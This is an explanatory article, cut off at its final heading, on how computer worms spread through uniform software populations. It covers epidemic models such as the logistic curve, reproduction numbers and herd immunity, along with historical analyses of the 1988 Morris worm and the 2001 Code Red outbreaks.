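# Internet worm epidemics in uniform software populations

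## What a worm is and how its spread is calculated

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without a person having to run it. It enters each machine through a flaw in that machine's software, then looks for other machines with the same flaw. Because very many machines run the same software, one worm can reach a great number of them quickly. In July 2001, a worm named Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, *Internet Quarantine*, 2003). Researchers describe such outbreaks with mathematics and vocabulary borrowed from the study of infectious disease. They call a machine that a worm can infect a "host" and an outbreak an "epidemic".

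Moore and colleagues trace the name "worm" to 1982, when Shoch and Hupp of the research laboratory Xerox PARC used it for benign programs that moved through a local network and did maintenance on each workstation. Shoch and Hupp took the name from the "tapeworm" program in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

### Worms, viruses and botnets

A virus also copies itself, but it inserts its code into an existing file or program and often has to wait until somebody opens that file. A worm is self-contained and usually starts by itself, according to definitions published in 2013 by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The difference mostly affects how fast they spread. *Malware*, Paxson's 2017 lecture for a computer security course, explains that every new copy of either program joins the search for victims, but a virus loses time at each step waiting for a user.

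Definitions differ on whether a worm can rely on a user's help to spread. NIST classes a program that emails itself to everyone in an address book, and runs when a recipient opens the attachment, as a worm. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, class it with viruses because it needs a user's help. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, concede that the line between worms and viruses "is not all that sharp". The calculations below are for programs that spread without user action.

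A botnet is a collection of hijacked machines controlled by one attacker. The term describes what happens after the break-in, which Paxson stresses can take any form, including a worm, a virus, a malicious web page, or a payment to someone who already has access. Many botnets have spread the way worms do. According to *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010), most botnets at the time still used worms' search methods to recruit machines or gather information about the network.

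### Shared flaws, and how a worm finds them

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw to take control. In a buffer overflow, for instance, the program stores incoming data in a fixed stretch of memory without checking that the data fits. The attacker sends too much, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory so that the machine runs the attacker's instructions. Weaver and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the major security flaws of the twenty years before 2003 allowed buffer overflows or related attacks.

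A patch is a correction that the software's maker publishes and that somebody then has to install on each machine, which often doesn't happen. Weaver and colleagues attribute this partly to neglect and partly to caution. A patch can break other things, so organisations want to test it first, and many save up several patches to test together. Until the patch is installed, the machine remains vulnerable, and attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw.

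Software is distributed by copying, so two machines running the same version of the same web server have the same flaws, and an exploit that takes over one will normally take over the other. The attacker has to do the hard part, finding the flaw and writing the exploit, only once. Security researchers call a uniform population like this a monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. Weaver and colleagues attribute monocultures to ease of administration, the skills that people commonly learn, and monopoly.

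The models use N, the number of hosts that a given worm can infect, which is called the vulnerable population. N is usually much smaller than the number of machines running the targeted program because it excludes patched machines and those behind a firewall, a filter that blocks incoming connections. Code Red infected 360,000 machines, a small fraction of the estimated 10 million with the web server it attacked, but Weaver and colleagues think they may have been essentially all the vulnerable machines reachable from the public internet.

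A worm also has to find these hosts. The models assume the IPv4 addressing system, in which an internet address is a 32-bit number, so there are 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. The worm scans by trying addresses one after another. It can work through a block in order, or it can pick an address at random, try to connect, send the exploit if a suitable program answers, and pick again. Nearly all random attempts fail, but the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which hosts run the vulnerable program.

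### The logistic model

Suppose that every infected host tries r random addresses per unit of time. Each try hits a vulnerable host with probability N/2^32. At the start nearly all vulnerable hosts are still clean, so an infected host causes on average

K = rN / 2^32

new infections per unit of time. K is the growth rate. Paxson gives his students a version with easy numbers: if 2% of all addresses run the vulnerable server and each infected host tries 250 addresses per unit of time, then K is 5.

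As the outbreak goes on, more and more hits land on hosts that already carry the worm. Write i for the infected share of the N hosts. A hit finds a clean host with probability 1 − i, and each infected host now causes only K(1 − i) new infections per unit of time. There are iN infected hosts, so together they cause iN × K(1 − i). Dividing by N gives the rate at which the infected share rises:

di/dt = K i (1 − i)

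Staniford and colleagues derive the equation in this way. Moore and colleagues take the same equation from epidemiology, where it is called the SI model, for "susceptible" and "infected". (They write β for K, but other papers use β for K/N, which often causes confusion.) The equation counts one infection twice if two infected hosts hit the same clean host at the same moment, but such double hits can be ignored. Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006) explain in *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies* that the chance of a double hit over a short interval δ is of the order of δ squared, so it drops out as δ goes to zero.

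The solution is

i(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has reached half the population. This is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. Long before T the growth is exponential, and the number of infected hosts doubles every ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. After T the worm runs short of clean hosts and the curve flattens out towards 100%. Staniford and colleagues found that it gave a reasonable first approximation to the traffic that Code Red produced in 2001.

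In a hypothetical outbreak, N is 400,000 and each infected host tries 5 addresses a second. About one try in 10,700 hits a vulnerable host. K is 5 × 400,000 / 2^32, or 0.00047 a second, which is about 1.7 an hour. The doubling time is about 25 minutes. Starting from a single host, the worm reaches half the population in ln(N − 1)/K, or 7.7 hours.

For most of those hours, few hosts are infected. After four hours the worm has infected about 800, or 0.2% of the total, and it reaches 10,000 after five and a half. It then takes little more than two hours to reach 200,000. Staniford and colleagues noted that an attacker could cut the slow early phase to a few seconds by collecting a list of 10,000 to 50,000 probably vulnerable machines in advance and having the worm attack those first.

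Now halve the vulnerable population and leave the worm as it is.

| | N = 400,000 | N = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate K | 1.68 an hour | 0.84 an hour |
| Doubling time | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |
| From one host to half the population | 7.7 hours | 14.6 hours |
| From one host to 99% | 10.4 hours | 20.0 hours |
| Hosts infected in the end | 400,000 | 200,000 |

Growth slows by half. The time to reach half the population does not quite double, because the smaller population is one doubling closer to its halfway mark. But every host that is still vulnerable eventually catches the worm, because the equation's only resting points are i = 0 and i = 1, and any K above zero moves i away from 0 and towards 1. A smaller N spares the hosts that no longer have the flaw and delays infection of the rest, which helps if people use the time to install patches.

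K depends on r and N only through their product, so an attacker can make up for a population half as large by making the worm scan twice as fast. The attacker can also raise K by having the worm skip addresses that aren't in use on the internet. Zou and colleagues cite a finding that internet routing tables covered only about 28.6% of all IPv4 addresses, and scanning only those multiplies K by three and a half. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposed defense that limits how quickly any machine may open connections to new addresses. If everybody adopted it, it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, though the growth would still be exponential.

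Staniford and colleagues remark that the speed of the outbreak depends only on K and "not at all on the number of machines". This is true for a given K, but for a scanning worm K itself increases with N. A few pages later, they conclude that widely used software attracts worm authors both because it offers more victims and because the worm reaches them sooner.

### Cleaning, the epidemic threshold and herd immunity

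So far infected hosts stay infected for ever. In reality their owners disconnect them or remove the worm. Suppose that owners clean infected hosts at a rate c, so that an infection lasts 1/c on average. The equation gains a second term:

di/dt = K i (1 − i) − c i

While the worm is rare, 1 − i is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to (K − c) i. The outbreak grows if K is larger than c, and otherwise it shrinks. The same condition has a more intuitive form. An infected host causes K new infections per unit of time and does so for a time 1/c, which makes

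R0 = K / c

infections in all. R0 is the reproduction number, the number of hosts that one infected host infects before somebody cleans it, when nearly all the others are still vulnerable. The condition R0 = 1 is the epidemic threshold. Below it an outbreak dies out by itself.

Above the threshold, the outcome depends on whether owners patch the hosts they clean. If they only remove the worm, a host can catch it again, and the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0, where new infections and cleaning balance. If they also patch each host, the outbreak peaks and then dies out, as in the Kermack-McKendrick model of epidemiology, on which Zou, Gong and Towsley based their 2002 model of Code Red. Even so, with an R0 of 4, about 98% of hosts catch the worm at some point.

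When owners clean infected hosts, the number of vulnerable hosts, N, determines whether the worm can keep spreading as well as how fast it spreads. Since K = rN/2^32, the condition K > c means that N must be greater than c × 2^32 / r. For the invented worm, if owners take a day on average to clean a host, R0 is about 40 and the minimum N is about 10,000.

Patching in advance can therefore protect even hosts that nobody has patched. Say that owners have patched a share p of the N hosts before the worm appears. An infected host then infects R0(1 − p) others, and this falls below 1 once

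p > 1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 4, the required share of patched hosts is 75%. On average, three of the four hosts that an infected host would have infected are then immune, so each infected host infects only one more. With any more patching, the worm dies out without reaching most of the remaining vulnerable hosts, an effect called herd immunity.

Moore and colleagues doubt that thresholds help much against worms. Earlier work on computer viruses relied on them, but a worm typically infects hosts many orders of magnitude faster than a virus does, while people clean up at roughly the same pace. The invented worm supports this doubt. Its R0 is 40, so to prevent an epidemic, owners would have to patch 39 of every 40 hosts beforehand (a herd immunity share of 97.5%) or clean each infected host within 36 minutes on average. Ordinary maintenance does not reach the threshold for a fast worm. The threshold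 matters more for slow worms, and for the later question of how a mixture of different programs changes it.

### Assumptions

All of these formulas assume random contact, in which every infected host is equally likely to reach every vulnerable one. Firewalls break this assumption, and so do worms that scan nearby addresses more often. Moore and colleagues think that rescaling the growth rate can account for such scanning. Staniford and colleagues are less confident, because vulnerable machines cluster in some parts of the network and the model would have to include those clusters. Both can be right, since a rescaled K may fit the curve well enough after an outbreak even though nobody can calculate it beforehand from r and N alone.

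The model also uses the same K for every host, whether it is a home computer on a slow line or a server in a data centre. It keeps N fixed, although people install patches during an outbreak and switch machines off at night, and it keeps r fixed, although a worm's own traffic can clog the network and slow its scanning. Zou and colleagues suggest that the human reaction is the more important omission for a slow worm, and congestion for a fast one.

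The equations describe an average outbreak, but a real one starts with only a few infected hosts, so chance can speed up or slow its early spread. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm similar to Code Red 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55% of the vulnerable hosts on average, but a defender preparing for 95 outbreaks out of 100 had to plan for 80%. An outbreak can also die out by chance, even above the threshold. If cleaning and infection both happen at constant rates, an outbreak that begins with one host dies out with probability 1/R0, which is one in four for an R0 of 4 and one in forty for an R0 of 40. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, treat the spread as a branching process, in which each infected host infects a random number of others, and use this model to develop an automatic method for stopping a worm in its early stages.

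## 1988: the Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 machines at universities, companies and government research centres. By the next morning it had spread across the United States and made many machines unusable. It was the first major network-wide attack on computer systems, as Spafford wrote in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*. A US court later convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

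### The night of 2 November

Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm within days. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), by two members of the MIT team, describes both the program and the night it spread. They call it a virus, but it fits the definition of a worm used here. The logs of Cornell's mail program show somebody testing one of the attacks from 19 October, and the worm infecting a second Cornell machine at 5:04 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November. Others believed that the worm started at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, on a machine that its author had reached by remote login from Cornell.

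Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, lists some of the infections that followed. In Eastern time, the worm reached the RAND Corporation in California at 9:24 p.m., Berkeley at 10:04, the University of Maryland at 10:54 and the University of Utah, where Seeley worked, at 11:49. The times are approximate, and Eichin and Rochlis put Berkeley's infection almost an hour later.

At the University of Utah, the worm infected the computer science department's main machine. The machine's load, the average number of jobs waiting for its processor, was between 0.5 and 2 on a normal evening. It reached 5 thirty-two minutes after the infection and 16 forty minutes later. At 1:06 a.m. the machine reached its limit of 100 running processes and nobody could use it. An administrator killed all the copies of the worm at 1:20, but twenty minutes later new copies had pushed the load to 27, and he shut the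 machine down.

The MIT Statistics Center had the same trouble on Thursday. Its staff spent hours removing the worm, but the machines kept reinfecting one another because the staff were cleaning them without patching them.

Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out a first patch at 5:58 a.m. on Thursday and advised sites to rename the C compiler, which the worm needed on every machine it entered. Many sites learned of this late because they had shut down their mail or disconnected from the network. Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, had posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. that explained how to block the worm, but it took almost two days to arrive because a mail relay on its path had been shut down in response to the worm. Reynolds (1989) estimates in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* that administrators had cleared most machines within 48 to 72 hours. The US Defense Department's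 research agency then funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, known as CERT, to give sites a point of contact for future incidents.

### Three ways in

The worm had three ways of breaking in. Each, if it worked, gave the worm access to a command interpreter, the program that carries out typed commands, on the victim machine. Through it the worm sent a 99-line C program, which Eichin and Rochlis call the "grappling hook". The victim machine compiled and ran this program, which then connected back to the infecting machine and fetched the rest of the worm.

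The worm spread partly through sendmail, which handled mail on most machines running Berkeley Unix, the version of the operating system developed at the University of California. Sendmail had a debug mode that let testers address a message to a command instead of a person. The worm put sendmail into this mode and addressed its message to a command that removed the mail headers and passed the rest to the command interpreter. Several people had told Berkeley during an earlier release that debug mode was enabled by default, but the next release and Sun's versions still shipped that way. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), the attack often failed at busy sites because their machines processed incoming mail only every 30 to 90 minutes, while the worm waited just two minutes for its grappling hook to connect back.

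The finger service, which let outsiders see who had an account on a machine and whether they were logged in, was vulnerable to a buffer overflow. The worm sent it a 536-byte request, more than the buffer could hold, and the excess overwrote the address at which the program was due to continue. The new address pointed back into the request, where the worm had placed instructions that started a command interpreter. These instructions were written for the processor of the VAX, a computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Sun's finger program could be overrun in the same way, but the VAX instructions only made it crash.

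The worm could spread without exploiting a programming error, by guessing passwords and using trusted logins. On Unix machines of the time, any user could read the file of encrypted passwords, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and compare them with the file without leaving a trace in the security logs. It tried an empty password, the account name and the user's own names, then its own list of 432 words, then the 24,474 words in the machine's spelling dictionary. According to earlier experience that Spafford cites, the simple guesses could work for up to 30% of passwords where users were careless. When a guess worked, the worm looked through the user's files for other machines where that person had an account, and tried the same password there. Many machines also kept a list of other machines whose users could log in remotely without a password, and the worm used these logins too.

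The worm took its targets from lists of trusted machines, users' mail-forwarding files and routing tables. It also contained routines for guessing addresses on nearby networks, but Eichin and Rochlis never saw it attack a guessed address when they ran it under observation, and they doubt that these routines worked. Random scanning would have been nearly useless in 1988. With 60,000 machines in a space of 4.3 billion addresses, only one try in about 72,000 would have reached any machine, vulnerable or not. Because the worm spread along existing connections, a machine's risk depended on which others it was connected to, and the formula K = rN/2^32 doesn't describe this outbreak.

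### Why only VAX and Sun-3 machines

The grappling hook travelled as source text, which any machine with a C compiler could compile and run. The main part of the worm travelled as two compiled files, one for the VAX and one for the Sun-3, a workstation made by Sun Microsystems. The worm tried both files in turn without checking which type of machine it had reached. On any other processor neither file ran, though the attempts used up computing time.

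The worm also needed Berkeley's network programs. Seeley notes that it could not infect System V, the rival branch of Unix, unless somebody had added those programs. Even a VAX could be partly protected if it ran Ultrix, Digital's own version of Unix, which shipped without a finger service and with sendmail's debug mode off.

### Why the machines overloaded

Morris had tried to limit the number of copies on each machine. A new copy looked for another one already running there, and if it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to determine which would quit. Spafford found that one copy in seven skipped this check and never took part in a later one. He thought this exception was probably meant to defeat administrators who might run a fake worm to make real ones quit.

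Even if the check had worked perfectly, a machine that received 70 copies would therefore have kept at least ten of them on average. The check failed when several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, because most of them failed to set up the connection it required and kept running. Slow machines caused the same error. A copy that lost the draw still went on attacking until it had tried the obvious passwords and ten words from its list.

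Each new copy also started with no record of which machines earlier copies had infected, and it tried to infect another machine after every round of password guessing. The number of infected machines could therefore level off, as in the logistic model, while the number of copies kept growing until the machines ran out of memory or process slots.

The reinfection errors made the worm spread faster, because a machine with ten copies attacked others more often than a machine with one. But Eichin and Rochlis call these errors critical to the worm's ultimate failure, because people noticed the load and fought back. A worm limited to one copy per machine might have stayed unnoticed for much longer.

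### The figure of 6,000

Most accounts say that the Morris worm infected about 6,000 machines. The number goes back to a television interview at MIT on the Thursday evening of the outbreak. James Bruce, the university's vice president for information systems, and Jeffrey Schiller, who managed the campus network, told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected an estimated 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The 60,000 came from a presentation at an internet engineering meeting the month before. The 10% was "a pure guess", according to Eichin and Rochlis. Some reporters explained that they had applied MIT's percentage to the whole internet, but others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

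*Computer Security* (1989), a report to Congress by its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, then repeated the figure as "up to 6,000 computers". People who had studied the worm closely were vaguer. Spafford wrote of thousands of machines and Seeley of "hundreds or thousands". Clifford Stoll, who fought the worm at Harvard, surveyed the network and counted about 2,000 computers infected within fifteen hours.

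Even if the guess was right for MIT, there is no good reason to apply it elsewhere. MIT's largest computing project had deliberately switched off sendmail's debug mode, which would make MIT's share lower than that of a less careful site. Many other sites had no machines that the worm could run on. A message from Stanford said that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines and mentioned about 2,500 of them. Taken literally, that means more than 1,250 infections at one university, which is hard to reconcile with 2,000 in the whole country. The worm deleted its own files and many sites discarded their logs, so an accurate count was probably impossible by the time anyone wanted one.

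The number of infected machines was probably in the low thousands, and 6,000 is better treated as an upper limit than as a measurement. Nobody knows how many VAX and Sun-3 machines were vulnerable. Without that number or hourly infection counts, researchers cannot fit an epidemic curve to the outbreak.

### The first argument about diversity

Eichin and Rochlis listed "Diversity is good" among the lessons of the worm. It had attacked the most widespread operating system on the internet and the two most popular types of machine, but most machines on the network were never in danger. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that a wider variety of implementations was "probably good, not bad", and compared this directly to genetic diversity in biology. Stoll similarly argued that if every system on the network had run Berkeley Unix, the worm would have disabled all of them.

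The observation holds even if the figure of 6,000 is badly wrong, because it depends on which machines the worm could run on, not how many it reached. But it supports only the more modest of the two possible benefits of diversity, which is that machines without the flaws escape infection, as they must in any model. It is unknown whether the presence of those machines also slowed the worm or shielded vulnerable machines nearby.

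Some of the other machines escaped only because Morris had not supplied a compiled file for their processor. Spafford thinks the worm could have spread much further with files for other makes of computer on the network, such as Pyramid, Sequent and Gould. It had room for 20 files and carried three, including the source of the grappling hook. Ohio State University escaped completely because the worm could not run on any of the machines it might have found there, and a few more files might have changed that. Extending the finger attack to other machines would also have been easy. Spafford asked three graduate students to write a version for the Sun-3, and they had it working in under three hours.

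Differences between programs gave better protection. Even with an extra file, the worm could not have entered Ultrix through finger, because Ultrix had no finger service to attack. But a machine had to be safe against all of the worm's routes. At about 6 p.m. on Thursday, a network engineer at MIT saw the worm attacking from a machine that everyone had thought was immune because its sendmail had debug mode switched off. The worm had come in through finger, for which Berkeley did not publish a patch until 10:18 that night, sixteen hours after the one for sendmail. So a site that had chosen a different mail program could still have lost its machines through finger or a weak password. Worms of the 2000s with several routes of entry raise the same problem on a larger scale.

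Spafford, by contrast, expected some people to respond to the worm by restricting communication or promoting "a diversity of incompatible software options", which he called "entirely the wrong reaction". He thought this would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people who knew any one system well enough to defend it. He also thought sendmail was too complex for anyone to check, and proposed replacing it with a set of simpler programs.

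The events of 3 November give him some support. Teams at Berkeley and MIT worked on the same code and traded results by telephone and network, and one patch could work at many sites because they all ran the same program. Eichin and Rochlis themselves report that every site that made quick progress had the Unix source code. Uniform software sped up both the worm's spread and the cleanup, and the epidemic threshold depends on both rates.

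The two positions are closer than they sound. Spafford objected to incompatible software, whereas Eichin and Rochlis wanted more implementations, and different mail programs can exchange messages if they follow the same protocol. This resolves Spafford's worry about communication but not his worry about expertise, because each additional program needs people who know it well enough to repair it overnight.

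## 2001: Code Red and the first fitted growth curve

Random scanning was nearly useless in 1988 but had become practical by July 2001, when about one address in 12,000 belonged to a machine with the same flaw in Microsoft's web server, IIS. Code Red scanned for these machines on 19 July and infected about 359,000 of them. Several networks counted its scans each hour, so researchers could test the logistic model on a real outbreak.

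### The flaw and the failed first version

The flaw was a buffer overflow in the part of IIS that handled requests to a search index. An attacker could take over the machine with one overlong request. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, dates Microsoft's patch to 26 June, but Microsoft's security bulletin is dated 18 June. Either way, owners had more than three weeks to install the patch before the main outbreak.

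The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July. Each infected machine ran 99 threads that generated addresses, tried them one after another and attacked any machine that answered. In some cases a hundredth thread defaced the infected machine's web site.

Computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The worm's author had fixed the seeds, one for each thread, so every copy of the worm tried the same addresses in the same order. In *Code-Red*, a message to a security mailing list, Staniford (2001) worked out that growth would then be linear if all copies ran at the same speed. A newly infected machine starts at the top of the list, behind the first copy, and never catches up. All the copies together therefore find victims only as fast as a single copy would, with K new infections an hour in total instead of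 K for each infected host. At the K of 1.8 that Staniford estimated for the later version, this comes to about 43 new hosts a day.

Moore and colleagues confirmed the fault in the worm's number generator by monitoring a research network that covered one in 256 of all internet addresses. Machines infected with the first version all probed the same 23 addresses in that network. When the researchers rebuilt the generator from the worm's code, it produced the same 23 addresses. The first three machines to probe the network were not on any of the worm's address lists, so the worm's author had probably broken into them separately to start the outbreak.

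### 19 July

At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a version of Code Red with a random seed began to spread. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 machines a minute, and by midnight UTC Moore and colleagues had counted 359,104 infected machines. The worm then stopped spreading, as programmed, and began flooding the White House web site with traffic. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) explains that this attack was easy to disable because the worm aimed at a fixed numerical address and first checked that a web server was answering there.

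The worm lived only in memory, so a reboot removed it. But the rebooted machine was still vulnerable, and on 19 July the worm reinfected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. It could not infect printers, routers and DSL modems with built-in web pages, but its requests crashed some of them.

Most of the infected machines don't seem to have been professionally run web servers. In August, the number of infected machines rose sharply at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. Moore and colleagues suspect that many were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Among the machines they could classify by name, home broadband and dial-up connections outnumbered web servers by about forty to one. Many people who needed the patch therefore had no reason to think a warning about web servers applied to them.

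### Fitting the curve

Staniford posted his analysis less than eight hours after the worm stopped. Ken Eichmann of the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio had published hourly counts of attempts to reach web servers on his network. Because the worm chose addresses at random, a fixed share of all its scans landed there, so the count was proportional to the number of infected machines on the whole internet. Staniford adjusted a logistic curve by hand in a spreadsheet until it matched the counts, and got a K of 1.8 an hour.

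The 2002 paper by Staniford and colleagues gives the other two values, a midpoint T of 11.9 hours and a ceiling of 510,000 scans an hour. The right-hand column below is calculated from all three values.

| Hour of the day | Scans counted | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13,746 | 500 |
| 9 | 16,819 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 36,589 | 16,200 |
| 11 | 116,083 | 84,300 |
| 12 | 295,348 | 277,900 |
| 13 | 466,542 | 448,100 |
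| 14 | 520,973 | 498,600 |
| 15 | 513,513 | 508,100 |

The curve is deliberately lower than the counts because the network was already receiving about 13,500 unrelated probes an hour. Even allowing for those probes, it is somewhat low at hours 10 and 11.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the number of scans because the number of distinct machines sending them lags behind the outbreak. An infected machine is counted only after one of its scans reaches the monitored network. Eichmann's network had 65,536 addresses, so a machine trying six random addresses a second would take about three hours on average to reach it. Moore and colleagues monitored a network 256 times larger, which the same machine would reach in under a minute on average.

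Analysts had so far disassembled only the version with the fixed seed, which could not have produced exponential growth. Staniford concluded from the fit that somebody must have released a corrected version that morning, and disassembly of the new worm later confirmed this.

The shape of the curve gives K = rN/2^32, but not the scan rate r or the population N separately. Moore and colleagues found N by counting infected machines. Their fit uses an N of 360,000, a K of 1.6 and a midpoint of 16:00 UTC. That is noon in Ohio, which matches Staniford's midpoint. With this N, each infected host must make 5.3 tries a second to produce a K of 1.6, or 6.0 to produce a K of 1.8.

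The worm's code makes these rates plausible. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that a thread waited at most 21 seconds for an address to answer, so an infected machine's 99 threads together made at least 4.7 tries a second. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes a second, which would imply a K of 3.3 if each probe went to a new address. But probes probably outnumbered tries, because Windows repeats the opening packet of a connection when nobody answers, so one try shows up as two or three probes.

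### A doubling time of 23 or 37 minutes

The doubling time, ln 2 / K, is 23 minutes for a K of 1.8 and 26 minutes for a K of 1.6. But *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red a doubling time of "about 37 minutes", as does *Inside the Slammer Worm*. Staniford co-wrote both papers, so a disagreement about the data is unlikely.

The error is probably in the conversion. For Slammer, the first of these papers equates 7 new infections per host per minute with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds is about a seventh of a minute, or 1/K, which is the time the infected population takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Doubling takes only 69% of that time. The same mistake with a K of 1.6 per hour for Code Red gives 37.5 minutes. This is an inference, since the calculation is not shown, but no other published K for Code Red leads to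 37 minutes.

Eichmann's counts also rule out the longer doubling time of 37 minutes, which would allow only a threefold rise in an hour. Excluding unrelated probes, scans rose about 4.5-fold between hours 10 and 11, even though the worm was already starting to run short of new victims.

### Where the simple curve fails

A logistic curve never falls, but the number of scans fell steadily from about 20:00 UTC until midnight. Zou and colleagues attribute the decline to two things the simple model leaves out. People were cleaning, patching and disconnecting machines while the worm spread, and the worm's traffic was overloading some routers, which slowed its scanning.

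Their two-factor model changes the logistic equation accordingly. Write s for the share of hosts that are still vulnerable, i for the share currently infected, and j for the share that the worm has infected at any time so far:

ds/dt = −K(t) s i − m s j

di/dt = K(t) s i − c i

K(t) = K₀ (1 − i)^η

Owners remove infected hosts at a rate c. They also protect hosts that the worm has not yet reached, and do so faster as j rises, because people hear about the outbreak from its victims. The last line represents congestion. Zou and colleagues set η to 3, so K falls to about half its initial value once 20% of hosts are infected, and to an eighth at 50%.

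The two-factor model reproduces the decline in the evening. It also gives a lower estimate of the worm's spread. Staniford and colleagues thought that Code Red had found almost every vulnerable server by about 19:00 UTC, but under the two-factor model it had found roughly 60% of them.

The better fit is weaker evidence than it looks because Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to match the data, and a curve with that many adjustable numbers can match a decline even if the model is wrong about the cause. Their evidence for congestion is mostly indirect. One router manufacturer reported that scans to unfamiliar addresses had filled the memory of some routers and forced them to restart, but researchers disagreed about whether the worm had disturbed routing across the whole internet.

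As evidence of the human response, Zou and colleagues note that more than 150,000 of the 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before midnight. Moore and colleagues, who collected these data, found that most machines stopped in the last hour of the day, so some may have reached the worm's programmed stop early because their clocks were fast. In their first analysis, they wrote that "many" machines had been patched, rebooted or filtered during the day, but in the published paper they wrote "a few".

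The scan rate allows a rough check on the 60%. If each infected host tried at least 4.7 addresses a second and K was no higher than 1.8, then N, the number of vulnerable machines, cannot have been much above 450,000. The worm would then have infected at least about four fifths of them by midnight. Many could still have escaped infection, though probably fewer than the two-factor model implies.

### The return in August

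Machines with wrong clocks kept the worm active through late July, and it began to spread again on 1 August. This second outbreak was nearly a controlled test of the formula K = rN/2^32, since the code was the same and only the number of vulnerable machines, N, had changed. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of about 0.7, or 39% of the July value, and concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines since July.

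Other measurements suggest that owners had fixed fewer machines. Moore and colleagues saw about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77% of the July total. They also checked 10,000 of the machines infected in July every day from 24 July, and found that only 32% had the patch when the worm returned. The time of day may be one reason for the gap. In July the worm grew through the American morning, but much of the August growth took place before 13:00 UTC, when most American offices were still closed. Machines that were switched off would have slowed the worm as much as patched ones.

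Counting addresses is also unreliable over longer periods, because many internet providers give a machine a new address each time it connects. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten minutes. The count can also be too low, because several machines can share one address.

### How quickly owners patched

Among the machines that Code Red infected in July, the share that had been patched grew by only 1.5 percentage points a day in the last week of the month, although the news media covered the worm heavily and predicted its return. The share rose quickly, from 32% to 64%, only when the worm returned.

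Extrapolating back from 32% at that pace suggests that only about a fifth of the victims had the patch on 24 July, five days after the outbreak. Patching can therefore explain at most half of the 150,000 machines that stopped scanning on 19 July, and reboots, filters and fast clocks must account for the rest.

Patching rates varied widely by country. On 14 August, 66% of the surveyed machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States had the patch, but only 20% in South Korea, 15% in Taiwan and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues think warnings were not reaching people who did not speak English. Universities did better than businesses, with 81% of .edu victims patched compared with 56% of .com victims. These percentages seem to leave out the many addresses that did not answer the survey, some of which may have been offline or behind new filters.

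### Code Red II

On 4 August somebody released a different worm that used the same flaw. It was named Code Red II after the text "CodeRedII" that it contained, though it shared no code with the first. Its exploit worked only on Windows 2000 and crashed IIS machines running Windows NT. Code Red II was more dangerous to its victims because it installed a back door that let anybody control the machine. In September, the Nimda worm used these back doors as one of its several routes of entry.

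Code Red II also searched differently. It made only one try in eight at a completely random address. Half of its tries went to addresses that shared the first 8 bits of the infected machine's own address, a block of about 16.8 million, and three in eight went to addresses that shared the first 16 bits, a block of 65,536. Suppose that the larger block contains n₈ vulnerable hosts and the smaller one n₁₆. The growth rate for a given infected host is then

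K = r × (3/8 × n₁₆/2^16 + 1/2 × n₈/2^24 + 1/8 × N/2^32)

If vulnerable hosts were spread evenly over all addresses, the three fractions would be equal and K would be the same as for random scanning. Vulnerable hosts cluster because an organisation tends to install the same software on all its machines, and only this clustering makes it useful for a worm to prefer nearby addresses. In a block of 65,536 addresses with 100 vulnerable hosts, a try by Code Red II was about seven times as likely to hit one as a random try over all addresses, given 360,000 vulnerable hosts in total. In a block with no other vulnerable hosts, a try was less likely to succeed than a random one unless the larger block had a high density of them.

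Once inside a company's firewall, such a worm could also spread quickly among internal machines that random scanning from outside would never have reached. Its spread therefore depends more on how uniform the software is within one organisation than on the average across the whole internet.

Nobody fitted a comparable curve to Code Red II. Staniford and colleagues explain that a model would need data on how vulnerable hosts cluster, and that the two worms were competing for the same machines. Moore and colleagues could not tell the worms apart because their network recorded only the opening packets of connections and contained no vulnerable hosts, so it received none of the local scans. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory could distinguish the worms by their requests. By the time of the 2002 paper, it had seen 125,000 hosts with Code Red II and 139,000 with the original. Code Red II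 shut itself down on 1 October, as programmed, but the original kept returning every month.

### The 15-minute forecast

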